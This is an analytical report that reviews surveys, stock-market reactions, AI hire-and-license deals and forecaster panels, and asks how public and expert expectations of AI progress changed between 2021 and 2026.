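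*Disappointment or hype?* reports cautious coverage of AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. This need not contradict Bareis, because the 208 articles in the paper's detailed analysis date from July 2021 to June 2022, and ChatGPT appeared five months later. In these articles, journalists wrote more often about AI falling short of earlier promises than about spectacular prospects. Over half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five mentioned mass job losses. Grand claims were rare and came mostly from people developing the product being discussed. When such people were the only sources, 71 percent of articles mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent when none of the sources had a stake in the product.

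The two studies suggest that ChatGPT changed news coverage of AI more than developers' steady promises did. Developers were already making large promises in 2021, which reporters mostly treated with caution. The number of AI articles in the three newspapers fell after 2019, then rose sharply in 2023.

Researchers disagree about the tone of that later coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* cites two studies that found more emphasis on risks than before and one that found mainly positive reports. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises another study, which found that newspaper headlines became more negative after the launch, especially in regional papers.

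Politicians may also have come to believe the narrative. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that "we" had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Bareis attributes this change to hype, but it could equally be a reaction to better models, and von der Leyen's remark is not enough to tell which mattered more.

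### Worry rose in 2023 and then stopped rising

The best poll from both before and after the launch comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results:

| Date | More excited | Equally both | More concerned |
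|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Pew worded the question differently in 2021, when it described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech. This difference matters less because the December 2022 poll, which found hardly any change in concern, can almost serve as a second measurement from before ChatGPT. Pew began that poll 12 days after the launch. By then only about a fifth of the users in Rauchfleisch and colleagues' data had tweeted about ChatGPT, and most of the public was probably slower than Twitter users to notice it.

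It then rose by 14 points in less than eight months. Most of the net change came from the middle group, which shrank by ten points. GPT-4, the new Bing and the two open letters all came out in those months, so the poll can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from that of hearing experts warn about extinction. The poll does rule out the possibility that ChatGPT itself immediately alarmed the country.

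Concern then stayed between 50 and 52 percent for nearly three years, while AI systems improved greatly. If concern depended on what AI systems could do, it should have kept rising. People may have formed a general attitude toward AI in 2023 and interpreted later news to fit it.

Other polls did find more negative views in 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55 percent of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the figure was 44 percent a year earlier and that the 2026 poll surveyed 1,397 adults.

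Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* describes a similar turn in the company's surveys with Bentley University. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent the year before. Before this rise, attitudes had improved for two years. These comparisons cover only the period after ChatGPT's release, so they can't measure a reaction to it, but they show that worry can fall during two years of rapid AI progress.

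Pew's results may have stayed flat while Quinnipiac's shifted because Pew asks how people feel about AI and Quinnipiac asks what effect they expect it to have. Someone who moves from expecting slightly more good to expecting slightly more harm might still choose Pew's middle answer, which 37 percent chose in June 2026.

### Expectations that moved without worry

Pew also asked how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent. The share more concerned than excited about AI went from 51 to 52 percent, a change within the margin of error. Many Americans therefore came to expect fewer jobs without becoming more worried about AI overall. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 percent, so those who changed their answer had probably been unsure or expected little difference.

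A person might newly expect job losses because she thinks capable machines will arrive earlier, or because she has always expected them by 2040 but now doubts that new kinds of work will appear. So a rise in expected job losses doesn't necessarily mean that people expect capable machines sooner. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Nearly eight in ten of Gallup's respondents expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, a larger share than in Pew's poll, even though Pew asked about 20 years. Part of the difference may be that Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 14 percent chose.

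People can also expect economic benefits from AI and still view it negatively. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that an index of American opinion on AI stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026, which is on the negative side. The underlying survey of more than 7,300 adults found that people expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs.

Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. About 75 percent rated AI at least as good as people at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. But nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even for the tasks where they rated it most capable.

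Americans have not become friendlier to AI as more of them have used it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37 percent to more than half within a year, while the share who expected harm from it rose by 11 points. The share who said AI affected their daily lives "a lot" stayed at 21 percent.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Americans Use AI More but Express Low Trust* (2026) also found that a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This comes close to measuring surprise, but respondents were recalling their old expectations, and memory is unreliable. They also did not say what they now expected or when.

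### When people expect it to happen

Sociologists at Umeå University in Sweden did ask for dates. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 took part. For each of six developments, people first said whether AI would lead to it. Those who said yes then chose a period, from less than one year to more than 20. Adding up the periods gives these results:

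| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| Machines doing all jobs as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% |

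Most Swedes did not expect any of the developments in the table except the medical breakthroughs. But the "never" column probably exaggerates their scepticism, because someone who thought there was a 40 percent chance of machines doing every job would reasonably have answered that it would not happen and been counted as "never". AI Impacts avoids this problem by asking researchers for probabilities.

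Swedes who expected machines to do all jobs generally expected this fairly soon. Nearly half of them chose ten years or less, and only about a fifth chose more than 20 years. The typical respondent in this group expected it in 11 to 15 years, or between about 2035 and 2039. Fors Connolly and colleagues write that people placed such developments more than 20 years away, but that was the most common answer only for uncontrollable superintelligence. The Swedish public disagreed mainly about whether machines would ever do all jobs, rather than about when.

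More respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do all jobs as well as people, although a superintelligence should be able to do most jobs. AI researchers gave similarly inconsistent answers about tasks and occupations. Perhaps people think of nurses and plumbers when they read "all jobs" and of a computer in a film when they read "superintelligent". Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made their respondents more sceptical.

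People who expected more from AI also tended to fear it more. The researchers sorted respondents into three groups by their patterns of answers. About 11 percent of the largest group, the optimists, expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65 percent of the second group, which expected both medical progress and serious harm. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave slightly later dates for superintelligence, which suggests that learning about AI does not always shorten a person's timeline.

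The Swedish team asked only once, so nobody can say what the same people would have answered before ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, surveyed US adults in 2021 and 2023 and found that opposition to building AI with a mind of its own had grown. In 2023 the median forecast for sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences, was five years away. That is much sooner than most of the Swedish answers, but a machine could in principle be sentient without being able to do anyone's job.

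### Experts, company staff and everyone else

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), German researchers Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 statements from the same set of 71 about the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". With answers converted to scales from −100 to +100, the experts on average rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5).

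The two groups nevertheless agreed fairly well about which developments were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73. In their largest disagreements, the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, and less likely that it would improve health or become humorous. The experts came largely from the researchers' own contacts and mailing lists, and most worked in Germany, so they may not represent the field.

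The public's estimates of how likely a development was had no significant connection with how positively they judged it. Perceived risks and benefits explained nearly all the differences in approval between developments. Pollsters therefore can't infer how likely people think a development is from how much they approve of it.

In the United States, the gap between experts and the public is wider on some points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that experts expected generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, to assist with 80 percent of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 percent. On jobs, 73 percent of experts were positive about AI's effects, compared with 23 percent of the public.

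In August 2026, Anthropic compared the public's expectations of AI with those of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. A Korean summary of the report, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It notes that the two groups held similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about how far it would improve.

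Both groups also estimated how much of their own work AI would be able to do by 2030. The average was 75 percent of working hours among staff and 28 percent among employed adults. Part of this gap may reflect differences in their jobs rather than in their expectations about AI. Many people at an AI company write software, which AI already does well, while many other workers drive, cook or care for patients. A programmer and a nurse who agree about AI's future should therefore still give different answers. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because everyone is forecasting the same event.

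Sacher and colleagues also asked people who use AI at work how much time it saves. Among staff, 59 percent said a task took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 percent of other users. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. The researchers take this to mean that the groups share a theory of the labor market but have had different experiences of AI.

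That is plausible, but experience is not the only difference. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, as the early timelines of AGI researchers suggested. Staff also have a financial interest in their employer's success, which may make them more optimistic, but they may have seen unreleased models that justified their optimism.

Even the public's answers implied fast economic growth. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 percent among adults, about twice the usual rate of recent decades, and 17.1 percent among staff. The model calculated growth from answers about time savings and other matters, and few respondents would have named such a number themselves.

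### The missing experiment

None of these surveys can show how much seeing AI in use changes a person's forecast. Comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate this effect, because people who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to try it. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, but no good published one seems to have shown people AI output and then measured their timelines.

In a useful experiment, half the participants would spend an hour giving a current model tasks from their own jobs, and the other half would do the same with a much older model. Both groups would then predict when machines will have several precisely described abilities, and predict again a month later. Participants would need to choose the tasks themselves, because a researcher who selects the output could make almost any model look brilliant or useless.

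December 2022 would have been the easiest time to compare people who had used a chatbot with people who hadn't. By March 2026, only 27 percent of Americans said they had never used AI, according to HotHardware's report on the Quinnipiac poll. Some of them presumably avoid it on purpose, so their reactions would be a poor guide to how everyone else responded when ChatGPT was new.

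## Share prices and the AI deals of 2023 to 2026

In mid-December 2022, Pew found that Americans were hardly more worried about AI than a year earlier, but investors had already begun to revalue companies because of ChatGPT. Daily share prices show this reaction, although they reflect expected profits rather than the expected pace of AI progress.

### ChatGPT and the companies whose work it could do

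Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, tested whether investors favored companies whose employees do work that ChatGPT can do. They used a language model to classify 19,265 tasks, from 923 occupations in the O*NET job database, by whether ChatGPT would help someone do them more effectively. They averaged the results for each occupation, then used millions of public employee profiles to estimate the mix of occupations at each listed US company.

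By this measure, ChatGPT could help with 40 percent of the work in white-collar occupations and 9 percent in blue-collar and service occupations. Starbucks, Walmart, UPS and Tesla were among the large companies with low exposure.

The researchers then sorted the companies into fifths by exposure and compared their share returns from November 30 to December 14, 2022. The most exposed fifth returned 0.45 percentage points a day more than the least exposed, or almost 5 points over the period. The gap was 0.44 points a day after adjusting for movements in the wider market, and 0.35 after also adjusting for traits such as company size and profitability. It did not close over the next three months.

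Technology companies do not explain the result, because the fully adjusted gap was slightly larger (0.38 points) without them. The timing is a bigger problem. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chair of the US Federal Reserve also signalled slower interest-rate rises, and share prices jumped across the market. The adjustments should remove most of that effect. But two weeks in one December count as a single event, no matter how many companies are in the sample, and the share prices of companies with similar workforces may rise together for reasons unrelated to AI.

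Eisfeldt and colleagues think investors expected exposed companies to save on wages. Exposure through the core tasks of a company's occupations raised share prices 75 percent more than overall exposure did. Employers later cut job advertisements most for the exposed occupations. If this explanation is right, share prices reflected beliefs about what ChatGPT could already do for businesses, and investors could have bought the same shares even if they expected no further progress in AI.

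*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* measures exposure differently, by whether a company's shares tend to rise in weeks when paid use of AI grows quickly. From January 2024 to April 2026, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed by 0.60 percent a week. Excluding weeks when leading laboratories released models, the gap was still 0.34 percent. Investors therefore seem to have changed their expectations in weeks without a release too, presumably as companies reported earnings and spending plans.

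### Why a cheap model hurt Nvidia

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step. It was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent in a day. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters that this cut Nvidia's market value by $592.7 billion, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street.

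*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes investors' reaction mainly to R1's cost. R1 was about as good at mathematical and scientific reasoning as o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model on the market. Nvidia's share price would have risen if it measured belief in AI progress. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek estimated that training the underlying model cost $5.576 million. Stanford's AI Index had estimated computing costs of about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and later analyses raised doubts about the company's claims.

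If a new method does the same work with a tenth of the chips, people must use ten times as much AI to keep Nvidia's sales from falling. Nvidia's lower share price implies that investors had come to think it more likely that efficiency would grow faster than use. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) said investors had been "forced to reconsider the outlook for capital expenditure". If this explanation is right, shares in companies that buy many chips should have risen. Meta's rose by 1.9 percent, but those of Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell.

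The delay is odd if prices already reflect all public information. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure in December 2024, a month before the crash. Specialists noticed R1 immediately, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the peak of public attention on January 27. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store. Perhaps investors had missed the figure, or the app's popularity convinced them that it mattered. Either way, the date of the crash shows when investors started paying attention, at least a month after cheap training became possible.

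Demand for chips did not collapse. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use grew more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource as they learn to use it more efficiently.

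Investors who sold in January 2025 may have been rational, since a price should fall when a bad outcome becomes more likely, even if it never happens. But Nvidia's 17 percent fall is hard to justify. If a slump in chip demand would have halved the company's value, a fall that large would require the probability of a slump to rise by 34 percentage points, which is a lot to infer from one company's cost estimate.

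Taboga compares R1 with Kimi K3, a model that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released on July 16, 2026. Kimi K3 was also close to the best models of its day, but Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three times that of some slightly weaker models. The price changes around the two releases were:

| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
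|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI laboratory) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Zhipu had offered the best open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and it had few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models, but they lost little because they sell many other products.

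These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against treating them as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip shares generally and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Even so, expectations about the speed of AI progress don't easily explain the pattern, because both models were near the frontier. Investors' concerns about whose profits each model threatened would explain it better.

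### Hiring the staff without buying the company

Google bought all of DeepMind in 2014. From 2024, large companies increasingly chose hire-and-license deals instead, sometimes with a minority stake in place of a license. The reported sums were large:

| Date | Buyer and start-up | Reported payment | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | founders, 70 employees and a license |
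| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | about $2.7 billion | founders, some researchers and a license |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | about $15 billion | chief executive and a large minority stake |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | about $2.4 billion | two founders, research staff and a license |

Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, hiring its founders and about two-thirds of its employees. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed chip technology from Groq and hired its chief executive.

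According to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million to license its models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The total is about $9 million per person, within the range of $8 million to $13 million per employee that Google reportedly paid for DeepMind. But Inflection used the money to repay its investors, so the price probably depended partly on how much they had invested, which makes it weaker evidence of what Microsoft thought of Inflection's work.

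Merger rules probably encouraged hire-and-license deals. In 2026, companies had to notify American regulators of mergers above $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Companies often assume that this requirement does not cover hire-and-license deals, so regulators may hear of one only after it is complete. In The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was examining whether such deals were "an attempt to get around" merger review. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let companies avoid merger review.

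An FTC commissioner said in January 2026 that the agency could examine hiring deals even if the companies had not notified it of them. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that hiring a team with relevant know-how may count as a merger even if the buyer takes nothing else. The CMA opened its inquiry into the Microsoft and Inflection deal on July 16, 2024, and cleared the deal seven weeks later (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

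By January 2026, regulators had not undone any of the deals. That June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting them before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough.

Companies also have ordinary business reasons for such deals. A buyer that wants 70 researchers may not want the start-up's customers, debts or lawsuits. The rules therefore help explain the form of the deals better than they explain why companies wanted the people. The form makes it harder for outsiders to judge AI progress from the prices, because a buyer may pay extra to close quickly or avoid a long review. The payments also cover different things from deal to deal. Meta paid $15 billion for a large share of a business that prepared training data for many AI companies, so dividing that sum by the number of people who moved would not give a meaningful price per person.

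### What investors think of the buyer

The buyer's share price seldom shows what investors think of a laboratory, because the laboratory is too small relative to the buyer. Even the highest reported price for DeepMind, $650 million, was less than 0.2 percent of Google's market value at the time. If investors had thought DeepMind was worth twice what Google paid, Google's shares should have risen by less than 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from their normal daily movements.

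Larger purchases are easier to study. *When AI Acquires Data* (Fang, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,464 acquisitions of US companies from 2009 to 2019, each worth at least 1 percent of the buyer's market value. The researchers used the LinkedIn profiles of 8.5 million employees to count the AI skills, from a list of 67, that each buyer's staff reported in the year before the deal. They calculated the buyer's abnormal return from three trading days before the announcement to three after.

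Buyers' shares gained about 1 percent on average. Those of a buyer one standard deviation above average in AI skills gained a further 0.795 percentage points. Companies with more AI skills might also be better managed, so Fang and colleagues looked at how many graduates of nearby universities went into AI work. This should affect how easily a company can hire AI specialists, but not how well it chooses acquisitions. The link between AI skills and returns remained. The test is not conclusive, because a company near a leading university may also find better managers and meet more promising start-ups.

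The results measure investors' confidence in the buyer and provide little evidence about AI progress. Most of the acquired companies had nothing to do with AI. On average, they had 291 employees, of whom fewer than four listed an AI skill. An investor who came to expect faster AI progress would also have reason to buy shares in many AI companies, not only the one making an acquisition.

The results for different kinds of deals support this reading. AI-skilled buyers gained most when they acquired companies with a lot of data, which their staff could presumably use. They gained little extra from buying companies that also had AI skills. When buyers with few AI skills bought companies that had them, investors reacted badly, at least over the shorter periods. They seem to have doubted the buyers could use what they had bought.

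The sample also ends before the rise of large language models, and its list of AI skills includes older methods for analysing tables of data, so investors may judge today's deals differently.

### What happens to the technology

Fang and colleagues also counted patents before and after the mergers. They compared 188 completed deals with 58 withdrawn bids, because companies that were already becoming more inventive might be more likely to merge. When a buyer skilled in AI sought a company with a lot of data, total patents, AI patents and patent citations all rose more after completed deals than after withdrawn bids. When a buyer with few AI skills sought such a company, AI patents tended to fall after completed deals compared with withdrawn bids.

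The patent counts combine both companies, so they can't show whether the buyer developed the acquired firm's technology or only fed its data into existing projects. *Artificial Intelligence and Merger and Acquisitions*, an earlier version of the study, found little sign that AI skills spread between the two workforces after a merger. Buyers may also withdraw bids because they find problems with the target, which would make completed deals look better by comparison.

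Hire-and-license deals separate a technology from the people who understand it. The start-up usually keeps its software and can still sell it, but may no longer be able to improve it. In its *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Inflection, the regulator CMA noted that technology in this field "can quickly become obsolete without ongoing development". Windsurf, which made a programming assistant, lost its founders to Google and within days found a buyer for the rest of its business in Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Windsurf's product survived under different leadership, in competition with the people who had created it.

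### Do prices follow timelines?

No study seems to have tested whether an AI acquisition or a hire-and-license deal changed anyone's timeline. The closest evidence concerns model releases. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at US government bonds, which, unlike Nvidia's shares, do not depend on any AI company's profits.

A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it and holding it until it is repaid. In standard economic theory, yields should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, because they have less need to save. Yields should also rise if people fear that AI will kill them, because they would not live to spend their savings. Greater uncertainty could push yields down, because people save more as a precaution.

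Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, in some cases by more than 0.1 percentage points. The fall usually began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models, and it lasted for about six weeks afterwards.

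The researchers then checked how the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI had moved around each release. It moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. Over a shorter period of about six weeks centred on the release, the largest falls in yields also tended to accompany the largest shifts towards earlier dates. Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern in either group.

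This is the best evidence that some asset prices move with timelines, although the fall in yields is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations:

- Investors may have come to expect slightly slower growth in consumption, by about 0.05 percentage points a year.
- They may have thought an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, slightly less likely.
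- AI may mainly enrich wealthy households, which save much of their income and buy safe bonds.
- Investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer.

The data can't show which of these explanations is right. Investors and forecasters may have responded to the same news, but nobody knows what the investors concluded from it. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which makes it even harder to find a single explanation.

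Major releases did not reliably move this forecast earlier, since 30 coin tosses would produce a split at least as favorable as 17 to 13 about three times in ten. This would be expected if forecasters had already allowed for steady improvement, because some models would then beat their expectations and others would fall short. But forecasts of other AI abilities seem to have become more optimistic on average even around the 13 disappointing releases, so the result may be specific to this question.

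Researchers could apply the same method to acquisitions. They would need a list of deals with the date each became public, and a forecast that many people updated often. Metaculus did not exist when Google bought DeepMind. The later deals are few, and some happened within weeks of major model releases.

In November 2026, share prices fell while AI timelines shortened. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether their spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Five days after the sell-off, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting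 group, announced that it expected highly capable AI much sooner than before.

Forecasters and investors could agree completely about the technology. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres must repay its lenders on time, and a breakthrough in 2028 will not help it if it runs out of money in 2027. Even if it builds an extraordinary machine, it will earn little if three competitors sell something similar for less. An investor may therefore be right to sell without considering the machine, even if a forecaster who ignores these financial problems predicts its arrival correctly.

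A long fall in share prices can still affect AI timelines. AI companies pay for much of their computing power with money from investors and lenders, and those that can't raise it will build fewer data centres and train smaller models. Several years of scarce funding would probably have that effect, though a few bad weeks in November would not.

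## Benchmarks, mathematics and revised forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Share prices can fall while forecasters expect AI sooner, so asking people for dates and probabilities is the most direct way to learn what they expect. The large surveys of AI researchers did this at most about once a year. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has done it every month with a fixed panel. Several well-known forecasters have also begun to publish each revised forecast with their reasons, which makes it easier to tell what prompted the change.

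### A panel and a new measurement

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that includes computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer its questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025.

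Unlike AI Impacts, LEAP can follow the same people from one survey to the next. In its first wave, it asked participants to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank as 7, electricity as 8 and agriculture as 9. It repeated the question nine months later, in its eighth wave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Some individual answers changed more than the averages did, with 15 percent of participants raising their rating by more than a point and 11 percent lowering it by more than a point.

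The eighth wave of the survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question was about the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures it on software tasks. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

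On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast for December and about 20 minutes short of the other two forecasts.

News that arrives on a known date during a survey offers a rare chance to compare answers from before and after it. But the institute's summary gives only one median per group for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether forecasts were higher after May 8. Such a comparison would also be limited, because only four of the 22 days remained and late respondents may differ from early ones. A simpler check would be to look through the individual answers for forecasts below 3.1 hours made after May 8. Nobody who knew about the new result had reason to forecast so little, so any such answers would probably have come from people who had missed the news.

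Experts also seem to have expected progress to slow down. If the time horizon goes from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, it is doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027. But the median expert did not give this an even chance of happening until 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037.

The panel also forecast AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Quoting these dates without that assumption overstates the forecast, because half of an 80 percent chance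 is only a 40 percent chance by 2050. On the same assumption, experts gave a 75 percent chance by 2065, or 60 percent overall, so their overall chance would reach 50 percent around 2057.

### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress through 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee, but AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute first reported these predictions as probabilities, including a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

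Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that the slow scenario contained so much progress that it could lead panelists to treat large advances as the minimum. Bouchard later added that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 99 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 51 percent sure will both answer "30".

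Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so the slow scenario also covered futures with less progress. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. But by December 2025 the institute had changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

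Bouchard was right about the probabilities. The other objection, that the wording raised people's forecasts, remains open. Testing it would require a second version of the question with a less advanced slow scenario. The original scenario now looks less extravagant in mathematics, where AI solved some of the hardest problems within a year of the dispute. It may still be too fast for household robots, which Metaculus forecasters did not expect until 2032.

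### How the forecasts compared with results

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later scored a range of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

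Todd's clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He forecast that the best model would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected, and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

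Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected scores by adding percentage points when he should have multiplied. A model that goes from 2 to 4 percent has doubled its score, so an equivalent gain would take a model from 10 to 20 percent, not 12.

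Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so his article partly defends his own view. But he also reports a forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high, and points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

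Other people had predicted FrontierMath much better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, had run around the start of 2025. The 421 respondents forecast the best scores at the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
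| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |

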